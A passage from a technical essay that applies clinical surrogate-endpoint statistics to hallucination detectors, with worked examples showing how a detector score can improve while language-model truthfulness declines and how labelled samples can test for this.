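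In an extreme example, half of a model's claims are about famous people, and 90% of them are true. The other half are about obscure people, and 60% are true. The detector ignores what the claims say and passes a random 90% of the famous half and a random 60% of the obscure half. Overall, it flags 34% of the false claims and 22% of the true ones, so it looks better than chance. But if an intervention changed the score within either half, we couldn't infer from that change whether more or fewer of the claims were true.

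Giving both systems the same prompts does not remove this problem. It makes the systems comparable, but developers learn how the score relates to truth by comparing answers that differ in topic. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) make the same point about medicine in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*. Even when the treatment is randomised, a shared cause can still affect both the surrogate and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

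Language models used as judges may be especially likely to share the weaknesses of the systems they judge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared 14 models and found that those that wrote more accurate descriptions also tended to be better at locating hallucinations in text. The suggested explanation is that both tasks rely on what the model remembers. If so, a judge will often be weakest on the same topics as the system it is judging. This is an inference from differences between models, and the study did not compare topics in this way.

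Familiarity can also raise the score of a wrong answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted factual questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together. The more often they did, the more confidence models reported and the more consistently they gave the same answer over ten attempts, even when it was wrong. All the detectors tested did steadily worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely above chance where it was strongest. Training that pushed a model towards the most familiar answer could therefore improve a repeated-sampling score on questions where that answer is wrong.

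Question difficulty may also explain why wrong answers tend to be longer, a pattern that *The Illusion of Progress* found again in a separate benchmark, HaluEval. If hard questions cause both the length and the errors, an instruction to be brief will shorten the answers without correcting the errors.

### When score and truth change on different answers

Suppose an intervention raises the score only on history questions, while the score tracks truth only on chemistry questions. These two facts concern different questions, so together they don't show that the intervention makes answers more truthful. VanderWeele calls this a lack of transitivity. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox in terms of average effects, and we can't tell from an average which cases produced it.

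Detectors based on repeated sampling can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts at the question all give the same wrong answer. On two sets of questions and four models, semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. Probes trained and tested on the same set of questions did better on these errors, at 0.75 to 0.86, but still worse than they did on other errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), which calls the two kinds "Ghost" and "Flickering" hallucinations, found persistent differences in how well detectors catch them and warns that a single overall figure can hide these differences.

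Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Replacing a small model with a large one would still usually be a real improvement, but semantic entropy would exaggerate the share of errors removed.

An intervention that made a model repeat its mistakes would be more worrying. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports something close to this in reasoning training, which developers use to improve results in mathematics and code. Models became more likely to recall hallucinations they had produced during training, by 4.83% on average, even when they had retracted them in the same response. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions. The models also became less likely to abstain. These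 results concern recall, not detector scores, but the same change could plausibly affect semantic entropy.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, ten times each. Before training, it answers 70 correctly every time and gives ten different wrong answers to each of the other 30. A question with ten different answers has an entropy of 2.30, so the average over all 100 is 0.69. After training, the model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of 18 of those 30 questions. It also gets two of the original 70 wrong, with the same answer every time. Average entropy falls to 0.28, which looks like a large improvement, but accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. The score changed only because of the 18 questions, which the model still gets wrong. The two questions it newly gets wrong had zero entropy before and after training, so they didn't affect the score.

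Whether a question falls into a blind spot depends on the detector as well as the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested questions about scientists that models often got wrong even though they could answer correctly about each relevant fact separately. Detectors without access to evidence reached AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.66 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, while a method that compared the answers with full profiles of the scientists reached 0.99. An intervention that damaged a model's ability to use such facts together would probably leave most of the evidence-free scores almost unchanged, but a detector with the profiles would detect the damage.

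### A detector that is more accurate in one arm

An intervention changes the text that a hallucination detector scores, so it may also change the detector's accuracy. In a drug trial, by contrast, a laboratory can count extra heartbeats the same way whichever pill the patient took.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes on text from five models and found that every probe performed better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. A likely reason is that the larger models' text includes correct facts that the detector's underlying model has not learned, and the detector flags them as errors. This would make a large model look worse than it is when compared with a small one.

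Detectors also tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a detector trained on summaries with few hallucinations flagged too little in other material. Another detector, trained on data in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations, flagged too much where they were rare. A detector that partly reproduces its training rate is likely to understate a real difference between two systems.

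A detector's performance can differ only modestly between models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applied one probe, fitted once, to answers from six models, and the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.858 to 0.934. That is encouraging for comparing systems, but AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers from the same system. Two arms can have the same AUROC even if the detector catches a larger share of false claims in one than in the other at a fixed threshold, and the number of flags depends on those catch rates.

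### A worked example

In the control arm, 20% of claims are false. The detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. In the treated arm, 25% of claims are false, but the detector catches only 50% of them because the intervention has made them more fluent. It also wrongly flags only 5% of the true claims, because the writing is smoother throughout. The counts for 10,000 claims in each arm are as follows:

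| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| False claims that the detector flags | 1,600 | 1,250 |
| True claims | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| True claims that the detector flags | 800 | 375 |
| All flagged claims | 2,400 (24%) | 1,625 (16.25%) |
| False claims that the detector misses | 400 | 1,250 |

The score, which is the share of claims the detector does not flag, improves from 76% to 83.75%, while truthfulness falls from 80% to 75%.

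The detector is far better than chance in both arms. It is eight times as likely to flag a false claim as a true one in the control arm, and ten times as likely in the treated arm. For a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC is the average of the share of false claims it flags and the share of true claims it does not flag, which is 0.85 in the control arm and 0.725 in the treated arm.

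Among the claims that the detector passes, about 5% are false in the control arm and 15% in the treated arm, so someone who trusts these claims is almost three times as likely to be misled by a given claim in the treated arm. A developer who checked only the flagged claims would miss this and be reassured, because 77% of the flags are correct in the treated arm, compared with 67% in the control arm.

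### The condition for a reversed sign

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a formula that separates the two influences on the score. The paper is mainly about predicting how users will respond to a change in a product, but this part applies to any yes-or-no verdict. Let t be the share of claims that are true, k the share of true claims that the detector passes, and c the share of false claims that it catches. The score in either arm is

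score = k × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

because the claims that pass are either true ones that the detector passed correctly or false ones that it missed. With 0 for the control arm and 1 for the treated arm, subtracting one score from the other gives

observed effect = (k₀ + c₀ − 1) × (t₁ − t₀) + b

b = (k₁ − k₀) × t₁ − (c₁ − c₀) × (1 − t₁)

If the detector were as accurate on the treated answers as on the control answers, the scores could differ only because truthfulness differs, and the detector's mistakes would shrink that difference by the factor k₀ + c₀ − 1. The bias term, b, is how much the treated answers' score changes when we use the detector's real accuracy on them instead.

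In the worked example, the factor is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70, so the 5-point loss in truthfulness contributes −3.5 points. The bias term adds 0.05 × 75 + 0.30 × 25 = 11.25 points, so the detector score rises by 7.75 points.

If the detector is equally accurate in both arms, b is zero. The score then understates the effect but has the right sign, provided the detector is better than chance. Schultzberg shows that a real improvement appears as a loss when b is negative and larger in size than the rescaled improvement. By the same reasoning, a real loss appears as a gain when b is positive and larger than the rescaled loss, as it is here, where b is 11.25 and the rescaled loss is 3.5.

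A much smaller change in the detector's accuracy would have had the same effect. Suppose the detector still caught 80% of the falsehoods in the treated arm, but the rate of wrong flags fell from 10% to 5%. The bias term would be 3.75 points. The score would rise by 0.25 points while truthfulness fell by 5 points, even though the detector was more accurate in the treated arm than in the control arm. True claims outnumber false ones by three to one, so even a small change in the rate of wrong flags affects many claims.

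In Schultzberg's example the opposite happens, and the score falls while answers improve. In the control arm, the judge passes 90% of good answers and catches 95% of bad ones. The intervention raises the share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge now passes only 87% of them, perhaps because of their style. The rescaled gain is 1.7 points and the bias is −1.95, so the judge's score falls by 0.25 points. One known cause of such differences is self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour text they wrote themselves.

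The formula also covers the earlier routes because it only adds up correct and incorrect verdicts. Any reversal must appear as a difference between the arms in k, c or both. In the document example, the classifier flagged 69% of the false claims before the update and 17% after it. In the entropy example, if a wide spread of answers counts as a flag, the share of wrong answers flagged fell from 100% to 38%. A developer with reference labels from both arms can therefore notice the danger without knowing which route is causing it, but those labels are necessary.

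### Why more prompts do not help

Testing more prompts reduces random error but not b. If claims are independent, testing 1,000 in each arm of the worked example gives an expected 95% confidence interval of about 4.3 to 11.2 points for the change in the score. With 100,000 in each arm, the interval narrows to about 7.4 to 8.1. Both intervals exclude the true change of −5, so the larger test only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

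Schultzberg calculates how often this would mislead a team. If the real gain is 1.6 points and the judge passes good answers 3 percentage points less often in the treated arm, the measured effect has the wrong sign 58% of the time with 1,000 tasks per arm. The same calculation with 100,000 tasks per arm gives about 99%. The results of the smaller test are noisier, so the team might at least notice that they are inconclusive.

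A limit on how much the detector's accuracy can differ between the arms also limits the bias. Schultzberg shows that the size of b never exceeds the larger of the differences in k and c, which is 30 points in the worked example. A developer who knew the detector's accuracy in the control arm, and knew only that neither rate had moved by more than 30 points, could conclude that the true effect was between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 54.

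## Conditions that one experiment can test

The range in that example, from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 54, is wide because the developer has no reference labels for the treated answers. A few hundred labels would narrow it considerably. Statisticians have spent decades developing conditions to check when a trial has measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint. Most of these conditions also apply to detectors, although some must be interpreted differently.

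### The labels an experiment needs

The developer sends the same prompts to both versions of the system and runs the detector on all the answers. People then label a random sample of claims from each version, without knowing which version produced a claim or whether the detector flagged it.

Labelling only the flagged claims, where errors are much more common, can make false claims appear to fall when they have risen. In the worked example where flags fell from 24% to 16.25%, labelling every flagged claim would show false claims falling by more than a fifth, when they had actually risen by a quarter. The additional false claims are among the treated arm's 8,375 passing claims, and labels on flagged claims give no information about those.

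The developer does not have to label all claims at the same rate. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, study trials with missing outcomes and rely on two assumptions. The first is that among cases with the same trial arm, surrogate value and background characteristics, whether the outcome is missing does not depend on the outcome itself. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. A developer can therefore label half of the flagged claims and one in twenty of the passing ones, then weight each label by the number of claims it represents. If the developer labels only flagged claims, passing claims have no chance of being labelled, and weighting cannot correct for this. User complaints are a poor source of labels because people complain when they notice that an answer is wrong, which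 violates the first assumption.

### Prentice's criteria

Earlier definitions of a surrogate mostly required a strong correlation with the true endpoint and a plausible biological link. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter requirement that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint.

Let Z stand for the arm. For a detector that either passes or flags each claim, Prentice's main condition becomes

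P(true | verdict, Z) = P(true | verdict)

Once we know whether the detector passed a claim, knowing which arm the claim came from must not change the probability that it is true. Prentice wrote the condition for death rates over time, but the logic is the same. If it holds, the share of true claims in either arm is

P(true | Z) = P(true | pass) × P(pass | Z) + P(true | flag) × P(flag | Z)

The arm can now affect truthfulness only through the pass and flag rates. If those are equal in both arms, truthfulness must be equal too. A difference in the pass rate implies a difference in truthfulness only if the verdict is also informative, meaning that P(true | pass) differs from P(true | flag). With a graded score, changes at different scores could cancel out, so Prentice had to assume that they do not.

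Researchers often reduce the paper to a checklist. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, give four items:

- the treatment significantly affects the surrogate
- the treatment significantly affects the true endpoint
- the surrogate significantly affects the true endpoint
- the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint passes through the surrogate

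A developer can check the last item by regressing truth on score and experimental arm. The coefficient for the arm should be zero. If the checklist is applied literally, even a perfect detector would fail when the intervention does not change truthfulness.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a detector's scores might be a valid surrogate for truthfulness when the treatment is a change in retrieval, but not when it is training that alters the model's style.

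Prentice's example of breast cancer screening resembles the problem of choosing a detector's threshold. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis were at minimal risk, but narrow enough that women with one faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. A broader definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. Similarly, a detector that flags readily leaves few falsehoods among the passing claims in either arm, but its flags include both real errors and false alarms, in proportions that can easily differ between the arms.

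### The criterion applied to the worked example

Prentice suggested testing the condition separately among women with and without an advanced diagnosis. The equivalent for a detector is to compare the arms separately among the claims it passes and the claims it flags.

| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passing claims | 7,600 | 8,375 |
| False claims among them | 400 (5.3%) | 1,250 (14.9%) |
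| Flagged claims | 2,400 | 1,625 |
| False claims among them | 1,600 (66.7%) | 1,250 (76.9%) |

The criterion fails in both comparisons, because a claim is more likely to be false in the treated arm than in the control arm, whether the detector passes or flags it. If the detector had stayed as accurate as in the control arm, the false share of passing claims would have risen only to 6.9%, so most of the increase comes from the detector catching a smaller share of false claims.

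To see how many labels would reveal this, let p₀ and p₁ be the false shares among passing claims. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of labels per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

With 0.053 and 0.149, this gives about 150 passing claims per arm. Since most claims pass, a random sample of 200 claims per arm would include that many. Detecting a difference in overall truthfulness of 80% against 75% with the same power would take about 1,090 labels per arm. From the smaller sample, the developer would learn not to trust the score, but might not learn whether the answers had become worse.

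The figure of 150 assumes independent claims and correct labels. Claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, so it is best to draw each claim from a different answer. If labellers mislabelled 10% of true claims and 10% of false claims, the measured false shares would be 14.2% and 21.9%, and the developer would need about 390 labels per arm.

If the sample is too small, a detector that fails the criterion can appear to meet it. With 50 labelled passing claims per arm, the test would miss the difference about two times in three, and a developer might take the lack of a significant result as proof that the criterion holds.

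The criterion can also fail when the score rises because truthfulness has improved. Suppose an intervention cuts the share of false claims from 20% to 10%, and the detector still catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Among 10,000 treated claims, it would pass 8,100 true claims and 200 false ones. Only 2.4% of passing claims would be false, compared with 5.3% in the control arm. Prentice's equality fails here because the treated arm has fewer false claims for the detector to miss. An imperfect detector that is equally accurate in both arms will always fail in this way when truthfulness differs between them. A developer should therefore treat the failure as a warning only when claims with the same verdict are less often true in the treated arm.

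### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates capture a treatment's whole effect, so Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of it they do capture. They compared the treatment effect on the true endpoint before and after adjusting for the surrogate:

proportion explained = (unadjusted effect − adjusted effect) / unadjusted effect

Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate*, examine a later version. For a detector with two verdicts, it is

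PE = δ × γ / τ

where δ is the treatment effect on the pass rate and τ is the treatment effect on truthfulness. The remaining term, γ, is the share of passing claims that are true minus the share of flagged claims that are true, both in the control arm. Multiplying δ by γ gives the change in truthfulness that we would predict from the score if the control arm's relation held in both arms.

In the worked example, δ is 7.75 points and γ is 0.947 − 0.333 = 0.614, so the predicted change is a gain of 4.8 points. The actual change is a loss of 5 points, which makes PE about −0.95. A surrogate cannot explain −95% of an effect, so such a result is mainly useful as a warning.

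PE is also unstable when the true effect, τ, is small, because τ is in the denominator. If the predicted gain is 2 points, an estimated true gain of 1 point gives a PE of 200%, and an estimate of 4 points gives 50%. A few hundred labels per arm cannot reliably distinguish those two gains. PE can also understate how useful a detector is. In the example where false claims fell from 20% to 10% and the detector stayed equally accurate, PE is only 43%, and it would be the same for an improvement of any size.

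Taylor and colleagues tested whether PE measures the share of the effect that passes through the surrogate. They simulated a million hypothetical populations, each with a known mix of patients who would respond to treatment in different ways, and kept the 537,028 in which PE lay between 0 and 1. Its correlation with the true share was only 0.23. When they kept only populations with effects and associations typical of a real trial, the correlation fell to 0.09. The correlation rose when they added assumptions about how patients would respond if someone altered the surrogate directly, but researchers cannot check those assumptions with trial data.

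The share of the effect that passes through the surrogate is the wrong target for detectors anyway. It depends on what would happen if someone changed the surrogate by other means. In Taylor and colleagues' example, a second drug might raise an HIV patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the patient might live longer as a result. Score and truth are parallel measurements of the same answer, so changing the score would not change the truth. The share is therefore zero for every detector, even a perfect one with a PE of 100%, and the effect that PE counts as "explained" is only predicted by the score.

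*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that subtracts the two effects instead of dividing them. It expresses each effect as the probability that a randomly chosen treated case does better than a randomly chosen control case, counting a tie as half. In the worked example, this is 0.475 for truth and 0.539 for the detector's verdict, a gap of −0.064. The investigator sets a margin in advance and accepts the surrogate only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. This is an equivalence test, which rightly requires evidence that the two effects are close, so a surrogate will usually fail it if the sample is too small.

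A developer who expects small effects would need a much narrower margin than the 0.1 that Hughes and colleagues used in their simulations. With enough labels, the worked example would pass at 0.1 even though the two effects have opposite signs. Hughes and colleagues list separate assumptions for ruling out the surrogate paradox.

### Principal surrogacy

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed comparing what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. Patients whose surrogate would take the same pair of values, one under each treatment, form a principal stratum. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that the main requirement is causal necessity, meaning a treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it also affects the surrogate. So in groups whose surrogate would be the same under either treatment, the average outcome should be the same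 under both.

Investigators in a drug trial observe only one value of each pair, so they cannot tell which patients belong to which group. A developer can observe both values and identify each prompt's group, because both versions of the system answer the same prompts. If answers vary from run to run, the developer has to average over several runs. The invented example below has 1,000 questions, each with one answer from each version.

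| Verdict, control → treated | Questions | Correct in control arm | Correct in treated arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | 700 | 665 | 616 | −49 |
| Flag → pass | 140 | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| Pass → flag | 60 | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Flag → flag | 100 | 35 | 34 | −1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 770 | −30 |

The pass rate rises from 76% to 84% while accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. A developer reviewing an update might read only the answers whose verdict changed, which include 20 more correct answers than before. That review would miss most of the loss of accuracy, which is in the top row, where both the old and new answers passed.

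No imperfect detector is likely to satisfy causal necessity exactly, since its score would have to change whenever truthfulness did. Satisfying it would also not be enough to make the score useful for prediction. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* cites counterexamples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim in which one surrogate meets Frangakis and Rubin's definition but is useless for prediction, and another predicts well but does not meet it. For detectors, the approach is more useful for locating harm than for deciding whether to trust the score.

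### Conditions that exclude the paradox

A developer who only wants to know that a higher score has not come with less truthful answers can use weaker conditions than Prentice's. Hsiao and colleagues trace them to a 2002 paper by Wang and Taylor. Let μ₀(s) be the average truthfulness of control answers with score s, and μ₁(s) the same for treated answers. The paradox cannot occur if

- truth rises with score, or at least never falls: μ₀(s) and μ₁(s) do not decrease as s increases
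- the whole distribution of scores shifts upward: for every s, at least as many treated answers as control answers score above s
- truth at any given score is no lower in the treated arm: μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s) for every s

The proof turns the control arm into the treated arm in two steps. The first step replaces the control arm's distribution of scores with the treated arm's, but keeps the control arm's relation between score and truth, μ₀. Average truthfulness cannot fall, because scores have only moved up and truth does not decrease with score. The second step replaces μ₀ with the treated arm's relation, μ₁. Average truthfulness cannot fall here either, because μ₁ is never below μ₀.

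A rise in the average score is not enough for the first step. Suppose answers that score 0 are 20% true, those that score 50 are 80% true, and those that score 100 are 85% true. In the control arm, every answer scores 50. In the treated arm, 60% score 100 and 40% score 0. The average score rises from 50 to 60, but average truthfulness falls from 80% to 59%. An average can also mislead if truthfulness declines at the top of the scale, for instance because vague answers with little to check get the highest scores.

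The conditions are easy to check when there are only two verdicts. In the worked example, the first two hold, because the pass rate rises from 76% to 83.75% and passing claims are more often true than flagged ones in both arms. The last condition fails, because the share of claims that are true falls from 94.7% to 85.1% among passing claims and from 33.3% to 23.1% among flagged ones. Taylor and colleagues, writing about medicine, regard the first two conditions as natural and the last as plausible but less likely to hold everywhere. The same is probably true of detectors, because an intervention can easily change how convincing a false claim sounds.

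Hsiao and colleagues developed a statistical test for each condition, and the software package *SurrogateParadoxTest* (2026) runs them. One test compares the two score distributions. Another checks whether the curve relating truth to score ever slopes downward, and a third checks whether the treated arm's curve ever falls below the control arm's. The tests are nonparametric, so they do not assume that the curves have any particular shape.

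A developer should be able to compare the distributions easily, since every answer has a score. The other two tests can use only labelled answers, and a random sample may include few with low scores. Labelling extra answers from score ranges with few examples would help. As with Prentice's criterion, finding no violation in a small sample does not prove that the condition holds.

The paradox is impossible if all three conditions hold, but it can be absent even when one of them fails. Suppose that, in the worked example, the share of passing claims that were true had fallen only from 94.7% to 93%, and the share for flagged claims had stayed at 33.3%. The last condition would still fail, but overall truthfulness would rise from 80% to 83.3% because the increase in the pass rate would outweigh that drop. Hsiao and colleagues regard this as a serious difficulty, since a violation leaves the investigator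 unsure what to conclude.

*Novel Criteria* gives a condition for yes-or-no measures that comes closer to being necessary. If the condition fails, a process in which the paradox occurs could have produced the same data. The condition requires the surrogate's causal effect on the true endpoint to exceed a threshold calculated from the observed rates. A detector's verdict has no causal effect on truth, so it can never meet the condition. The method suits a surrogate such as blood pressure, which doctors can lower to prevent disease.

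### The next intervention, without labels

These tests all require labels from both arms, and a developer with enough labels can compare truthfulness directly. The score saves money only if the developer can use it to evaluate a later intervention without labelling those answers. Hsiao and colleagues point out that passing the tests in an earlier study guards against being misled by the surrogate in a later one only if the relation between the surrogate and the true endpoint stays exactly the same. They consider that unlikely, so they ask how much the relation would have to change before the effect on the true endpoint became negative.

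Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the curves μ₀ and μ₁ from study A, which measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint.
2. Generate a random pair of curves that deviate from the estimated ones by a controlled amount.
3. Apply the new curves to the surrogate values from study B and calculate the treatment effect they imply.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 500.

The resilience probability is the share of simulated effects that are negative, so a low value is good despite the name. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects. If it is the 10th, 90% of the effects are above it. The resilience set contains all the amounts of drift for which the bound is at least zero.

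As a rough example for a detector, suppose that in study A, 94.7% of passing claims and 33.3% of flagged claims were true in both arms. A new intervention then raises the pass rate from 76% to 83.75%, and nobody labels the answers. If the truth rates from study A still held, truthfulness would have risen by 4.8 points. Now suppose instead that the truth rate for each verdict in each arm drifts independently, following a normal distribution.

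| Standard deviation of the drift | Resilience probability | Resilience bound (10th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9% | +0.3 points |
| 6 points | 25% | −4.2 points |

The bound reaches zero when the standard deviation is about 3.2 points, so the resilience set contains every smaller value.

Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the true endpoint was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. Both measures were available for the 830 patients in the first trial, but only the surrogate was available for the 352 patients in the second. With moderate drift, the resilience probability was 1.4% and the bound was 0.41, which suggests a low risk of the paradox. With larger and smoother deviations, the bound became negative.

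The weakness is that someone has to decide how much drift is reasonable. Hsiao and colleagues set the amount by hand and say it is unclear how to estimate it from a single earlier study. In the worked example, truth rates at both verdicts were about 10 points lower in the treated arm than in the control arm. A developer who had assumed that drift has a standard deviation of 3 points would have treated that drop as practically impossible. The resilience set is more informative than the resilience probability because it lets readers judge for themselves how much a new intervention could change the relation.

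Another method deals with a different kind of uncertainty. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, start from the fact that each patient in a trial appears in only one arm, so investigators do not know whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones whose health improved. In a simple case, with ΔS and ΔY as one patient's treatment effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint, the method measures how much the surrogate helps to predict individual effects:

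usefulness = average of (ΔY)² − average of (ΔY − β × ΔS)²

The weight β determines how much the prediction relies on the surrogate. Many ways of pairing outcomes across the arms are consistent with the trial's data, so the method chooses the β that does best under the least favourable pairing. Setting β to zero ignores the surrogate and gives a usefulness of zero. If no other weight does better in the worst case, the data provide no robust support for using the surrogate. A positive worst-case value guarantees that the product of the effects on the surrogate and the outcome is positive on average.

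A developer who labels both answers to the same prompts can observe the pairing and has much less need to assume a worst case. An intervention can also be harmful even when alignment is positive. In the table of 1,000 questions, accuracy improved where a flag became a pass and declined where a pass became a flag. With β at 0.3, usefulness is positive, at 0.018, even though the pass rate rose and overall accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not by itself rule out the usual paradox, which concerns average effects.

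The method can also extend results to a population with a different mix of patients, if patients with the same characteristics respond the same way in both populations. This could help a developer whose new customers ask more medical questions, as long as the labelled sample already included such questions. The method would not justify applying the old relation to a new intervention that changes how the model answers them.

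## Whether score changes predict truth changes across many interventions

A developer needs evidence from many interventions to tell whether a relation between score and truth will hold for the next one. Medical statisticians came to the same view in the late 1990s and began to judge surrogates by collecting trials that had measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint.

### One point per intervention

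The best-known version of this approach comes from the biostatisticians Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, describe a simple form with two stages:

1. For each past trial, estimate the treatment effect on the surrogate and the treatment effect on the true endpoint.
2. Plot each trial as one point and fit a line that predicts the effect on the true endpoint from the effect on the surrogate, giving larger trials more weight.

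The full form fits one model to all the patients' data. It allows the two endpoints to be correlated within a trial, and it can use the surrogate's average in the control arm as a second predictor.

Trial-level surrogacy is the degree to which effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true endpoint across trials. The usual measure is the trial-level R-squared, written R². With one predictor it is

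R² = (covariance of the two effects)² / (variance of the effects on S × variance of the effects on Y)

R² is 1 if the points lie exactly on a sloping line and 0 if the line doesn't help predict effects on the true endpoint. Middling values are less impressive than they look. With an R² of 0.6, the prediction errors have 60% less variance than the effects themselves, but their standard deviation, which is in the same units as the effects, is only 37% smaller.

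Here is an invented set of eight interventions on a language model, with effects in percentage points.

| Intervention | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on detector score | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 |
| Effect on truthfulness | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | +4 | +3 | +4 |

The best-fitting line is

effect on truthfulness = −1.25 + 0.67 × effect on score

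and R² is 0.79. The line doesn't pass through zero, so a gain of 1 point in the score predicts a small loss of truthfulness.

Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical summary in 2006, the surrogate threshold effect. For each possible effect on the surrogate, the investigator calculates a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain a new trial's effect on the true endpoint 95% of the time. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the whole interval lies above zero. In the invented example it is 5.4 points, so a developer who saw the score rise by 4 points could not yet be confident of any gain in truthfulness. If the eight interventions had revealed the line and the scatter around it exactly, 4.5 points would have been enough. The extra 0.9 is the price of having only eight. (Both figures treat the measured effects as exact, which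 real ones never are.)

Even when R² is high, a treatment can need an unrealistically large effect on the surrogate to reach the threshold. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a surrogate is of little use. They divide the uncertainty of a prediction into three parts: the error in measuring the new trial's effect on the surrogate, the error in estimating the line from past trials, and the scatter of real effects around the line. A larger new trial reduces only the first. For this reason, the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues concluded that a surrogate validated in this way is always less efficient than the true endpoint. Doctors may accept that loss to finish a trial years earlier, but a detector can offer only cheaper measurement in exchange.

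The number of trials matters as much as the number of patients. Molenberghs and colleagues had five trials of risperidone, a drug for schizophrenia, and warn that fitting a line to five points may give an unreliable or overly optimistic R². When they instead treated each of the 176 investigators as a separate unit, R² was lower. But some investigators had treated only two patients, and all of them were testing the same drug. Similarly, a developer who splits one intervention into 50 topics could test whether the relation holds across topics, but not whether it would hold for the next intervention.

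### How medical surrogates have fared

Doctors sometimes give breast cancer patients drugs before surgery, and in some patients no tumour remains by the time the surgeon operates. These patients later relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others. But *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R² was 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). Drugs that cleared tumours in more patients did not reliably delay relapse or death.

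The successful surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, in trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type whose cells have too much of a growth protein. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, its R² for overall survival was 0.85 after the researchers left out one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. Some of the agreement is automatic, because a death counts towards both endpoints.

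One reason clearing tumours could fail as a surrogate is that doctors act on the result. They may give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain, which improves those patients' outcomes and hides any advantage of the drug that cleared more tumours. The same could happen in an AI product that sends flagged answers to a human editor. An intervention that reduces flags also reduces corrections, so the answers users see may improve less than the score, or not at all.

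A relation can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival (the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies) had an R² of 0.98 in 10 trials from a period when patients had few options after the first treatment failed. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* suggests that newer treatments given after the tumour grew had weakened the relation.

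Reviews of cancer research suggest that failures are more common than successes:

- Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015) covers a review by the oncologist Vinay Prasad and colleagues, in which most trial-level studies found little correlation with survival.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, of which one found a strong correlation with survival.
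- *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* found published evaluations of the surrogates behind 38 approved uses of cancer drugs. The correlation with survival was high for 10, moderate for 7 and low for 21. These were all uses without a documented survival benefit, so the sample leans towards failures.

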